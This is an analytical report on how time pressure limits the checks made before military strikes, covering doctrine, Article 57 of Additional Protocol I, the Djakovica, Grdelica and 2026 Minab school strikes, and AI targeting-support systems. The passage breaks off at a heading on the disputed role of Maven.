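# Time pressure and the checks that are possible before a military strike

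## What checks come before a strike, and what can be done when one raises a doubt?

Before a strike, armed forces try to confirm that the target is what they think it is, that attacking it is lawful, and that the attack will not do excessive harm to nearby civilians. How much of this they can do depends on how much time they have. For a planned strike on an ammunition depot, staffs usually start work three or four days ahead and can recheck anything that looks wrong. A missile launcher parked at the roadside may drive off within minutes, so one group has to check it while another looks for an aircraft to strike it. When a missile appears to be heading for a warship, the crew has only seconds to work out whether it is a missile and respond.

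Striking the depot is deliberate targeting, and striking the launcher is dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says deliberate targeting applies when there is time to put the target into a plan or the day's orders for aircraft, and dynamic targeting applies when forces find the target too late for that or the plan changes. It warns against equating the two with fixed and mobile targets. Planners can schedule attacks on most moving targets, and a building can become urgent at an hour's notice. A time-sensitive target is one that the joint commander, who commands all the land, sea and air forces in an operation, considers so fleeting or dangerous that forces must drop other work to strike it. The ship's defence fits neither category. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, excludes self-defence from its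 procedures.

### The checks

The heads of the US armed services put the matter as five questions that somebody must answer before any attack, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015):

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
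3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage expected, and does the decision belong to a higher commander?

A newer edition of these rules dates from July 2024. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite it in the August 2026 syllabus for the five-day course that qualifies damage analysts. The answers come from six checks.

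Positive identification is the decision, from observation and analysis, that an object or person is what the attacker takes it to be. The evidence may be a clear view, radio or radar emissions, biometric data, or a reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which friendly aircraft use to identify themselves in answer to a radio signal. NATO splits the decision into function and location, so identification fails if the description is correct but the location is wrong. US analysts must see an identification before they estimate any damage, and the attacking force must identify the target again just before it strikes. It makes sense to check identification first because feedback from operations indicates that most incidents of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) come from misidentified targets, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who give no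 figures. An analyst may correctly calculate that a bomb will hurt nobody outside a house, but that does not protect civilians inside if the house has been misidentified.

Target validation checks that a target serves the commander's aims and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when and how it may use force) allow the strike. In NATO a board does this, normally chaired by the commander and attended by operations, intelligence and legal staff. The staff also ask whether the sources of information about the target are accurate and credible. Among other things, validation finds targets that were identified correctly but should no longer be struck, such as a bridge that friendly troops now need to cross.

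The no-strike list is a register of places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack. Looking up a building is quick because other people have already done the work, but the list can be incomplete, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts to search imagery of the area for protected buildings missing from it. Some places are listed because of policy, not law. Germany attached a formal reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016), an earlier edition of the doctrine, to avoid implying that every attack on a listed place breaks the law.

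The collateral damage estimate comes next. It is a standard procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects near a target. In the US version, an analyst marks out a hazard area around the target, using a radius that depends on the weapon, and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves up to the next of five levels. The higher levels shrink the area by restricting the attack, for instance by setting the bomb to burst below ground, and the fifth includes a casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the procedure leaves out weapons that malfunction, fuel or ammunition that the strike sets off, and people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians.

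Legal advice catches strikes that are accurate and useful but forbidden. Military lawyers check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement and their own country's law. NATO wants them involved from the start and expects them to ask for more intelligence when they need it. But they cannot veto a strike, and the commander remains responsible for the decision.

The last check is approval by whoever holds engagement authority, the power to order a particular strike. A commander can often delegate this power, depending on the kind of target and the harm expected. This check helps prevent a weighty decision from falling to whoever is nearest. Under the 2016 doctrine, NATO authorised a level of collateral damage for each commander in advance. To exceed it, the commander had to ask the alliance's supreme commander in Europe and ultimately the North Atlantic Council, where the member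 governments sit. Under the American equivalent, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, targets above a set threshold go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Setting that threshold is a decision about time as well as control. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports from interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security personnel that the Trump administration lowered the level at which an official can authorise lethal force. In 2025 it also ended a programme that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Approval at a lower level is quicker, but it removes a person who might have questioned the strike.

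### Responses to a doubt

When a check comes back unclear, a person can obey, refuse, or choose a graded response between the two. The useful things to know about each graded response are how long it takes and whether somebody else has to answer.

1. Recording the doubt takes moments and needs no answer. NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and of the advice behind them. A note in a log does not alter the strike, but it lets an investigator find out later who knew what.
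2. Warning the person who decides is nearly as quick. Somebody has to hear the warning, but nobody has to reply. A US analyst who has no imagery less than 90 days old, for example, must tell the commander about the added risk.
3. Asking for confirmation does need an answer, from whoever gave the order or made the identification. It may take a minute if that person is on the radio.
4. Seeking a second source needs another sensor or another analyst, and the wait can be minutes or days. The source has to be independent, since two reports based on the same video are really one report.
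5. Consulting a lawyer needs an answer from a particular kind of specialist, who may want more intelligence before giving it.
6. Referring the decision upward needs an answer from someone with more authority, possibly in a distant capital.
7. Delaying needs no answer if the person who wants to wait also holds engagement authority. Anyone lower down normally has to get agreement.
8. Calling off a weapon already in flight needs no human answer, but it does need a weapon that accepts commands and somebody who is still watching. A crew steering a guided missile may be able to turn it onto empty ground. No crew can recall an artillery shell.
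9. Refusing needs no answer either. It ends one person's part in the strike and not necessarily the strike, because the commander can give the order to somebody else.

Delaying, calling off and refusing are listed last because they interrupt the attack itself, even though one person can sometimes do any of them in seconds. The four responses before them bring in new information or fresh judgement, but all four depend on somebody else replying, so they are the first to become impossible as time gets short. A person alone with a doubt and a few seconds is mostly left to choose between going ahead and stopping.

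Even when there is time to consult a second source, one may not be available, because intelligence agencies have limited capacity. US commanders can ask these agencies to "vet" a target, which means giving an outside opinion on what it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would leave the agencies too little capacity for the doubtful ones. The agencies' opinion does not bind the commander.

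### Time budget and latest decision time

The time budget is the time between detecting a target and the latest decision time, which is the last moment at which a decision can still take effect. Suppose that at 10:00 a drone crew spots a lorry that will enter a tunnel at 10:20. Passing the order and aiming take three minutes, and the missile's flight takes two more. The latest decision time is therefore 10:15, and the time budget is fifteen minutes.

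Asking the drone crew to look again takes two minutes and consulting a lawyer takes five, so both fit within the fifteen minutes available. Bringing a second drone overhead takes twelve minutes, which leaves too little time to consult the lawyer afterwards. Both checks fit if the lawyer works while the drone is on its way, but not if the lawyer needs to see the new pictures before answering. So it matters which checks depend on others, as well as how long each one takes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the steps of a strike on a fleeting target to run in parallel for this kind of reason. They also have staffs work out the time available once they have located the target, and update it as they track the target, because the deadline changes if the lorry stops for fuel or speeds up.

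Once the latest decision time has passed, delaying a strike has the same effect as refusing it, at least for that opportunity. Suppose the target is a lorry heading for a tunnel. A commander who says "wait" at 10:08 gives up very little, because he or she can still approve or reject the strike at 10:14. By 10:16 it is too late to strike, so "wait" means "no", whether or not the commander intended that. If headquarters takes until 10:17 to answer a question, even a "yes" comes too late. There may be another chance if the lorry comes out at the far end of the tunnel. Waiting carries less risk of losing the target in deliberate targeting, where something like an ammunition depot will probably still be there the next day.

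A strike can still be stopped after launch if the crew can steer the missile. If the commander approves the strike at 10:15, the missile leaves at 10:18, and the crew then has most of two more minutes to turn it away. That time is useful if a bus appears on the road, but it is a poor substitute for positively identifying the lorry, which has to happen before launch.

A check adds almost no delay to a strike if it is finished before the time pressure begins. NATO makes preparation in peacetime a priority because detailed analysis and specialist advice take so long. No-strike lists, rules of engagement and damage limits can all be set in advance. However, they go out of date. A list that was right in March can miss a school that opened in April, and earlier planning can't show who is walking past the target now.

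### What it costs to do nothing

In an attack, holding fire is usually the cautious choice because it spares people near the target, and the attacker may get another opportunity. Under its doctrine, NATO likewise presumes, when in doubt, that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action.

A rule such as "when in doubt, wait" is sound advice for the planner of the depot strike, but the ship could be sunk if its crew followed it. If the crew are unsure about an incoming object and wait past the latest decision time, they have in effect chosen not to fire, and if the object is a missile, it may kill some of them. If they fire and the object is an airliner, they kill the passengers.

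The line between attack and defence is not always clear, because some targets are classed as time-sensitive for the threat they pose to the commander's own forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a newly detected vessel approaching the force with weapons of mass destruction. Holding fire to check further could lead to a great many deaths, and the joint commander may accept a higher risk of error. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on what would happen if nobody fired than on whether the operation is called attack or defence.

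When the time budget is too short for a person to ask a question and get an answer, the checking has to happen earlier. Crews and commanders then rely on preset constraints, which are limits that people set before an engagement, such as a permitted area, target type, speed or time window. Some weapons have automatic modes that fire within these limits. Which of the six checks fit into the time that a given strike or defence allows? And at machine speed, is any response between obeying and refusing still possible, or do only the preset constraints remain?

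## What does the law of war require when there is little time?

The law of war sets no minimum time for checking a target. The main rules are in Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers usually call Additional Protocol I. Some duties in Article 57 require only what is feasible, and so require less when time is short, but others apply in full however little time there is. Firing in self-defence also counts as an attack, because the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence".

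### The duties in Article 57

A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) counted seven duties in the article, two of which contain the word "feasible". Under the first of these, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Most of positive identification and target validation falls under this duty to verify. The drone crew following a lorry towards a tunnel had fifteen minutes, so the law would not have required a second drone if the nearest one had been twenty minutes away.

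The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A staff with three days can order a smaller bomb or move the strike to a night when the offices next door are empty, while a pilot with five minutes can choose only among the weapons the aircraft is already carrying.

Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians "unless circumstances do not permit", for instance because a warning would give a missile launcher's crew time to drive it away. When attackers have a real choice between targets that would give a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in the least danger.

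The other three duties have no exception for lack of time. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only attacks, so the duty already applies when a headquarters decides how many analysts to put on a shift. It is so general that it is hard to say exactly what would violate it.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they anticipate. Urgency affects this comparison, because destroying a launcher that is about to fire at a city gives a greater military advantage than destroying the same launcher when it is empty. But a commander who expects excessive harm must not attack, even if there is only a minute left.

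Finally, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. The time at which this becomes apparent can matter a lot. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations war crimes court. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) covers an attack on vehicles near Djakovica, in Kosovo, that killed about 70 to 75 people. NATO aircraft had been bombing there since 11:10. Between 12:35 and 12:45 one aircraft apparently dropped three more bombs. At about 12:40 somebody raised a doubt, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. The order to stop until the target had been verified came at about 13:00.

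The committee nevertheless concluded that the attack stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians, and it advised against an investigation. That seems lenient, since the crews already seem to have thought that the convoy mixed military and civilian vehicles. But an odd convoy size is only a reason for doubt, and doubt falls mainly under the duty to verify. On verification, the committee thought that viewing the convoy from a lower altitude early on could have helped the crews.

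### Legal advisers

Under Article 82 of the Protocol, states must ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The article does not specify who decides when advice is necessary, which level is appropriate or how quickly the adviser must answer. Nor does it require a lawyer to review every strike, so a commander who cannot reach one in time has not broken the law for that reason alone. Some forces keep lawyers in the operations centre so that commanders can consult them during a strike.

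The state must meet this duty in advance. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its recent actions show how a government can create its own shortage of advice. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams whose job was to limit civilian harm. Abolishing the teams more clearly reduced the capacity for checks, because it removed people who could have done some of them. Replacing the top lawyers does not prove that fewer lawyers are on duty when a commander needs advice.

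### What "feasible" means

A precaution is feasible, by the accepted definition, if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances "ruling at the time", including both humanitarian and military considerations. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, discusses this wording, which matches a statement the United Kingdom made when it ratified the Protocol and a definition in the Amended Mines Protocol, a treaty on landmines and booby traps. Time is one of these circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists factors that include the importance and urgency of destroying a target, the weapons available, how close civilians are, and the safety of the attacker's own forces.

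Lawyers use "practically possible" to ask both whether a check can be carried out and whether it is worth the military disadvantage. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs that disadvantage. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians who escape death or injury, while the disadvantage may be delay, more risk to troops, or a lower chance of hitting the target. This makes the duty to verify unusual, because a state can lawfully skip a check when the military burden would be too great but cannot use that burden to excuse a deliberate attack on a civilian object.

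People can overstate how much legal checks hinder military operations. In *Law as “Friction”*, Schmitt and Jensen (2026) warn that people misjudge the effects of obeying international law if they treat it merely as a constraint. A check that stops a crew from wasting its only missile on the wrong lorry also has military value.

Boothby counts 174 parties to the Protocol. The United States is not one of them, so it has to follow only those of the Protocol's rules that are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably one of these rules. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) sets out the US Department of Defense's own reading, as given in the manual's current text from July 2023. The department uses the accepted definition of "feasible" and adds that much depends on "what time and other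 circumstances permit". It also says the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", as long as they assess the available information in good faith.

The Manual uses the phrase "feasible precautions", while the Protocol uses "all feasible precautions". Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, objected that leaving out "all" dangerously lowers the standard. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, noted in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the Manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government.

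Several of the department's examples of feasible precautions take little time when the decision comes. Staff can check a location against the no-strike list, and they can review approved targets at intervals before anyone orders a strike. Another example is to send a message, such as an order for a ship to stop, and see how the target reacts. This graded response also produces evidence, because a merchant ship will probably obey.

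### The reasonable commander

People who judge a strike afterwards need a standard for decisions on which honest people differ. The tribunal's committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to value military advantage and civilian lives the same way, and that even commanders would not always agree in close cases. It proposed asking how a "reasonable military commander" would have weighed the two, and expected such commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

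The US Manual applies a similar standard to verification. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources reasonably available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the advantage expected from the attack. The test is what the commander knew at the time or could have found out. A decision does not become unreasonable because a bus that nobody could have foreseen comes round a bend just before impact.

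Not knowing something is a weaker excuse when the commander could have obtained the information. Boothby argues that a decision-maker must consider all relevant information that is "reasonably available". Suppose another headquarters has pictures of the lorry picking up farm workers and would send them after a two-minute call. A reasonable commander with fifteen minutes would make the call, so ignorance of the pictures is no defence. A commander with only ninety seconds could not get them in time.

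Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that a commander must reach the same threshold of certainty for every attack. The US Manual has no fixed standard of proof either, but it requires an honest and genuine belief and rules out mere speculation. For example, being male and of military age does not make somebody a target.

The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status, and it has a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. Until 2023 the US department denied that customary law included any such presumption. It now accepts one as the starting point, but still lets commanders attack with "some doubt" if the available information indicates a military objective and they have taken feasible precautions. The United Kingdom applies the presumption only when the doubt is substantial.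 Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which is stricter, planners should call for more information even when the doubt is slight. These differences matter most when time is short, because skipping checks leaves more doubt, which makes the presumption more likely to protect the target.

### Two bombs at Grdelica

At about 11:40 on 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia with two guided bombs. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing, and both bombs hit it. The tribunal's committee reported at least ten people killed and 15 injured. Human Rights Watch (2000), in *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign*, counted 20 civilians killed.

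General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot was watching the aim point on a roughly five-inch screen and saw the train less than a second before the first bomb hit, too late to divert it. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the cockpit video, disputed the speed at which NATO had shown events and argued that there had been considerably more time. The committee did not have to settle this dispute, because even by Wenz's estimate the person guiding the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds, in a fast aircraft, while likely doing several other things. It found too little basis to investigate the first bomb.

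The second bomb is harder to excuse. By Clark's account, the pilot realised he had hit the train, believed he still had to destroy the bridge, circled back and aimed at the other end. Smoke and cloud covered the bridge as the bomb approached, and the train had slid forward into its path. The committee did not say how long the circuit took, but the crew already knew about the train when they began the new attack, so they cannot be excused, as they can for the first bomb, by having had only a few seconds to react. In the statement that the committee reprinted, Clark did not explain why the bridge had to be destroyed before the smoke cleared. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless, but all agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

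That decision was about criminal investigation. A state can fail to take feasible precautions without any individual committing a crime, so the decision does not settle whether NATO complied with Article 57. The committee's analysis also focused far more on the person guiding the bombs than on the planners, who had more time and could perhaps have found out when trains were due.

### Does it matter who caused the hurry?

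Lawyers agree that a lack of time can make a check unfeasible. They mainly disagree about whether this still holds when the attacker caused the lack of time.

On one view, urgency lawfully reduces what is feasible, whatever caused the urgency. The accepted definition refers to the circumstances "ruling at the time", and both the US department and Boothby contrast troops under fire, who may have to respond at once, with deliberate targeting. There is also a practical argument that almost any shortage of time can be traced to an earlier budget or staffing plan, and soldiers need a rule they can apply with the people and equipment they have.

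The opposing view is that an attacker who chose a fast process, or too few staff, cannot use lack of time as an excuse. Otherwise a force could reduce its own duties by speeding up. Article 57 partly supports this view because the duty of constant care applies to operations in general, and the duty to verify applies to those who plan as well as those who decide. The tribunal's committee also held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets. Wolf comes close to this view by treating a slower method, or more operators, as possible precautions. But he lets the attacker weigh the military disadvantages of both, so he does not rule out the excuse entirely, and neither does Article 57.

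Applying the test to each person's decision separately resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose five analysts work eight hours each and have to check 100 proposed targets. They have 24 minutes for each one. If their commander raises the number to 400, they have six. An analyst who uses those six minutes well may have done everything feasible. The commander, whose decision caused the shortage of time, has to show that checking fewer targets or finding more analysts was not practicable.

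With a fleeting target, the enemy usually determines how much time there is. If a launcher will drive off in ten minutes, a check that takes an hour is not feasible. The objection that the attackers created the urgency themselves applies only if they expected such targets and failed to prepare, for instance by leaving no lawyer on call. Some limits that the attacker has chosen also count when judging which checks were feasible, as the Djakovica attack shows. NATO's aircraft flew at 15,000 feet or higher to stay out of reach of air defences, which made it harder to tell tractors from military vehicles. The committee saw nothing unlawful in flying that high, although commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish civilians. Protecting the crews was a real military reason for the limit, and wanting to get through more targets in a day would justify a limit only if there were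 a comparable reason for it.

A ship's crew with twenty seconds to defend itself against a missile did not choose that time limit. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also points out that Article 57 requires "all reasonable" precautions at sea or in the air, instead of "all feasible" ones. Telling the crew to wait for a lawyer would make little sense. But their navy knew years earlier that they would have only seconds, so the argument about self-made urgency applies to its preparations. Boothby suggests that the duty of good faith covers those who buy, test, install, activate and monitor automatic defences, as well as their commanders. He adds that forces must use such weapons in a way that lets a person or machine properly determine that the target is military.

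A fixed building is the easiest case. A suspected arms store that has stood in the same street for a month will probably be there tomorrow, and a headquarters that wants to strike 50 buildings today has set that deadline itself. Urgency is a valid excuse only if there is another reason to hurry, for example because fighters are shooting from the windows at troops who cannot withdraw. Even for a fixed building, having time does not guarantee a good check. Just Security reports that U.S. strikes destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran.

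### Verification with AI decision support

Forces most obviously choose the speed of the process when they use a decision-support system to propose targets. Wolf divides this work into stages. People first decide which class of persons or objects is a lawful target. They then choose a method for sorting possible targets and the features the system should look for. The system proposes targets, an operator accepts or rejects them, and someone has to identify and locate each one. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to every stage, because an error at any of them can lead to an attack on a civilian.

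Most of these stages come before anyone is short of time. A force can measure in advance how often its system marks civilians as targets, and the operator's hurry before a strike does not excuse a failure to do so. The measurement also helps determine which further precautions are feasible. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people as targets and 20% are civilians. Halving the error rate would take 100 civilians off the list. If only 1% are civilians, halving it would take off five. The law might therefore require the force to wait for better software in the first case but not in the second.

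Well before a strike, commanders must also choose how closely a person must match the list of features before the system proposes them as a target. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 out of 100 people who show every feature are real targets, but half of all real targets do not show every feature, so a system that requires them all misses that half. A system that accepts weaker matches finds more real targets but also proposes more civilians.

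Another possible precaution is to give operators more time, which would mean fewer targets or more staff. Wolf illustrates the problem with reports by *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to rate most residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds reviewing each proposed target and checked only that the target was male. The facts are disputed, and Wolf does not assume that the reports are accurate. If they are, the legal question is mainly whether the people who set that pace could have allowed more time, rather than how well an operator used the twenty seconds.

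Slower work is not always safer, however. Wolf sees no inherent reason why an AI system would mark more civilians as targets than people do. If the software is both faster and more accurate, returning to the manual method would not be a precaution. This is a good reply to objections to speed itself, but the stronger objection is that a slower process was practicable and would have caught mistakes that the fast one missed.

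### What lack of time cannot excuse

Suppose it is 10:14, one minute before the deadline for deciding whether to strike the lorry. Nobody has reached the lawyer, and no second drone was free. If the crew has watched soldiers load the lorry with rockets and the road around it is empty, the strike can be lawful without either check, because the lack of time excuses leaving them out.

If the crew can see that the lorry is carrying farm workers and nothing else, the strike is unlawful however much time there is. The last paragraph of Article 57 says that nothing in the article authorises attacks on civilians. If the crew has seen nothing to indicate who or what is in the lorry, it may have no lawful target even after doing everything feasible to find out. In that case, the commander has to let the lorry go into the tunnel.

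## Which checks fit into deliberate targeting, and why can they still fail?

Deliberate targeting leaves time for all six checks, and usually for repeating any that give unclear results. Even so, US forces hit an embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, apparently striking the buildings they had aimed at. Both targets were fixed, so the need to strike before a target moved cannot explain the mistakes.

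### The joint targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases, called the joint targeting cycle. Suppose the target is an ammunition depot on the edge of a town.

| Phase | What happens | Main checks | What an objection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, guidance and intent | The joint commander makes the enemy's ammunition a priority and sets the criteria for identifying targets | Lawyers advise on the guidance | Almost nothing, because nobody has chosen a target |
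| 2. Target development and prioritization | Analysts describe the depot, locate it and propose it as a target | Identification, vetting, validation, no-strike list | A few hours of an analyst's time |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists choose a weapon and aim points | Collateral damage estimate | A new calculation or a different bomb |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander approves the target and the air staff assign aircraft | Legal review of the list, approval | Another target takes the depot's place |
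| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The crew plan the attack and carry it out | Second identification, last look for civilians | A wasted flight, or a switch to a spare target |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts study what the bombs hit | Comparison with what the staff intended | Too late for this strike, but not for the next |

The phases overlap, and lawyers can advise in any of them. Civil affairs staff also advise on protecting civilians and protected sites, so several kinds of specialist may see the depot's file before anyone approves the strike.

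Planners rarely have to start from scratch on a fixed target. Regional US commands keep databases of targets for their war plans and can normally give a joint commander a ready list, perhaps with a folder on each target. If the depot has been in the database for ten years, analysts did much of phase 2 long before the war. That saves a lot of time, but any mistake in the earlier work carries over into the new plan.

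Vetting is the check most likely to find such a mistake, because the opinion comes from outside the command, but it is optional in the 2018 joint doctrine. A later edition may have changed this, though the U.S. Air Force says readers need a military access card to open the joint doctrine, so a change might not be public.

### Three or four days of preparation

Air staffs usually take 72 to 96 hours to prepare the air tasking order, which tells squadrons what to attack on a given day. Suppose the depot is a target for Thursday at 06:00. On Monday the staff settle what Thursday's attacks should achieve, and on Tuesday the commander approves a ranked list of targets. Planners spend Wednesday matching aircraft, bombs and refuelling tankers to the list, and send out the order that evening. Meanwhile, other people are working on Friday's order.

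This overlap lets the staff delay a strike with little disruption. An analyst who doubts on Monday that the building is a depot can ask for a new satellite picture and lose nothing. If the picture has not arrived by Tuesday, the staff can move the depot to Friday's list. By Wednesday afternoon, postponing the strike would mean finding another target for the aircraft. At 05:00 on Thursday the tankers are in the air, and cancelling would waste their fuel and mean the crews had taken risks for nothing, but the bombers can still return with their bombs.

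More people also have to agree as the week goes on. On Monday the analyst may need only a supervisor's consent, but on Thursday morning somebody has to reach the person with engagement authority.

Planned strikes on ordinary buildings seldom have a deadline, but some other planned strikes do. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a bridge that ground troops want destroyed at a particular moment to trap an enemy force. Attacks on the first day of a war may also depend on surprise, since the enemy can empty a depot once the bombing starts.

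### The collateral damage estimate, level by level

The analyst stops at the first of the five US levels that leaves no civilian objects inside the hazard area.

1. The first level is a quick screen. The analyst confirms that somebody has identified and validated the target, marks its boundary, and looks for civilian objects within a wide radius that covers most conventional weapons. If the depot stands alone in a desert, the estimate is already "low" and the commander has a wide choice of weapons.
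2. The second level considers classes of weapon. Guided bombs usually allow a smaller radius. For unguided bombs and shells, the analyst also asks whether the target is big enough that those missing the aim point will still land inside it.
3. At the third level the analyst looks at particular weapons. A 500-pound bomb has a smaller hazard area than a 2,000-pound one, so choosing it may leave a nearby farmhouse outside.
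4. The fourth level adds detail about the surroundings and further restrictions on the attack. Solid walls protect people better than thin ones. A delayed fuse can make the bomb burst underground, and a different direction of approach can send fragments away from the houses.
5. The fifth level estimates casualties when civilian objects are still at risk after all this. The analyst uses tables of how many people are normally in each type of building by day and by night.

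Suppose a workshop next to the depot has 1,000 square metres of floor, a fifth of it inside the hazard area. If the table gives three people per 100 square metres by day, about six people are at risk. If nobody works there at night, the figure for a strike at 02:00 with the same bomb is zero. The real calculation has more steps, but it also depends on assumptions about who is usually there, so an unusual event such as a wedding in the workshop that night would make the answer wrong.

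A "low" estimate usually leaves the decision with the commander who already has authority over that kind of target. If the fifth-level estimate exceeds that commander's limit, a higher commander decides. The U.S. Air Force calls the highest category "sensitive targets". It covers targets where the expected harm to civilians, property or the environment exceeds a national threshold. It also includes some targets for political reasons, so a strike beside a foreign embassy might need approval in Washington even if the estimate is zero casualties.

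None of the five levels would show that a building listed as a barracks is actually a school. The first level requires the analyst to confirm that somebody has identified the target, but an old database entry may be enough to confirm this.

### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been part of that compound, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years.

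Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gave a final total of 156. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article from the small partisan outlet Crust News, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media gave higher totals, reported as at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) in March and as 168 in Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, repeats Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children, three more than the prosecutor's 120. The difference may be three missing children whose remains nobody has found.

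#### What is public

Recent satellite pictures showed a school. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people standing in front of the walled-off building and what appears to be fresh paint on its grounds and walls. The image was 89 days old on the day of the strike, just inside the 90-day limit after which US analysts must warn the commander. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

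In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report does not bind any court. According to Crust News, the experts thought the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

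#### What officials told reporters

The explanation of how the school became a target comes mostly from anonymous sources. In March they told the *New York Times* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the compound.

In June, Bloomberg reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed the mistake in 2019, when a review of possible targets showed that a site recorded as a naval facility was an elementary school. The analyst entered the correction in a software tool that had no link to the authoritative database from which US forces prepare strikes, so it never reached the commanders. At least one other tool for analysts' remarks also lacked this link. These details come from a summary by the Russian state broadcaster RT, reposted on an internet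 forum as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026). That is a weak source by itself, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, also reports that a note was missed and that systems did not exchange information.

In July, CNN reported a different failure, in which users ignored warnings from military intelligence systems that the information on the target was out of date. If both reports are right, one message never arrived and another arrived but was ignored. Better links between databases would fix only the first problem. The second warning could be useful without mentioning a school, because the age of the record was reason enough to order a new picture.

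Bloomberg's longer report in September described a "cascade of preventable failures". Its sources blamed old data and imagery, as well as cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians. They also said President Trump had asked for an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which left less time to compile targets. The cuts are well documented, and an inspector general found that the military no longer had the people or tools to meet two federal laws on civilian casualties. It is harder to show that any particular staff member lost to the cuts would have caught this mistake. A team that mapped schools near targets might well have caught it, but only if somebody had given the team the target list in time.

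#### The disputed part played by Maven

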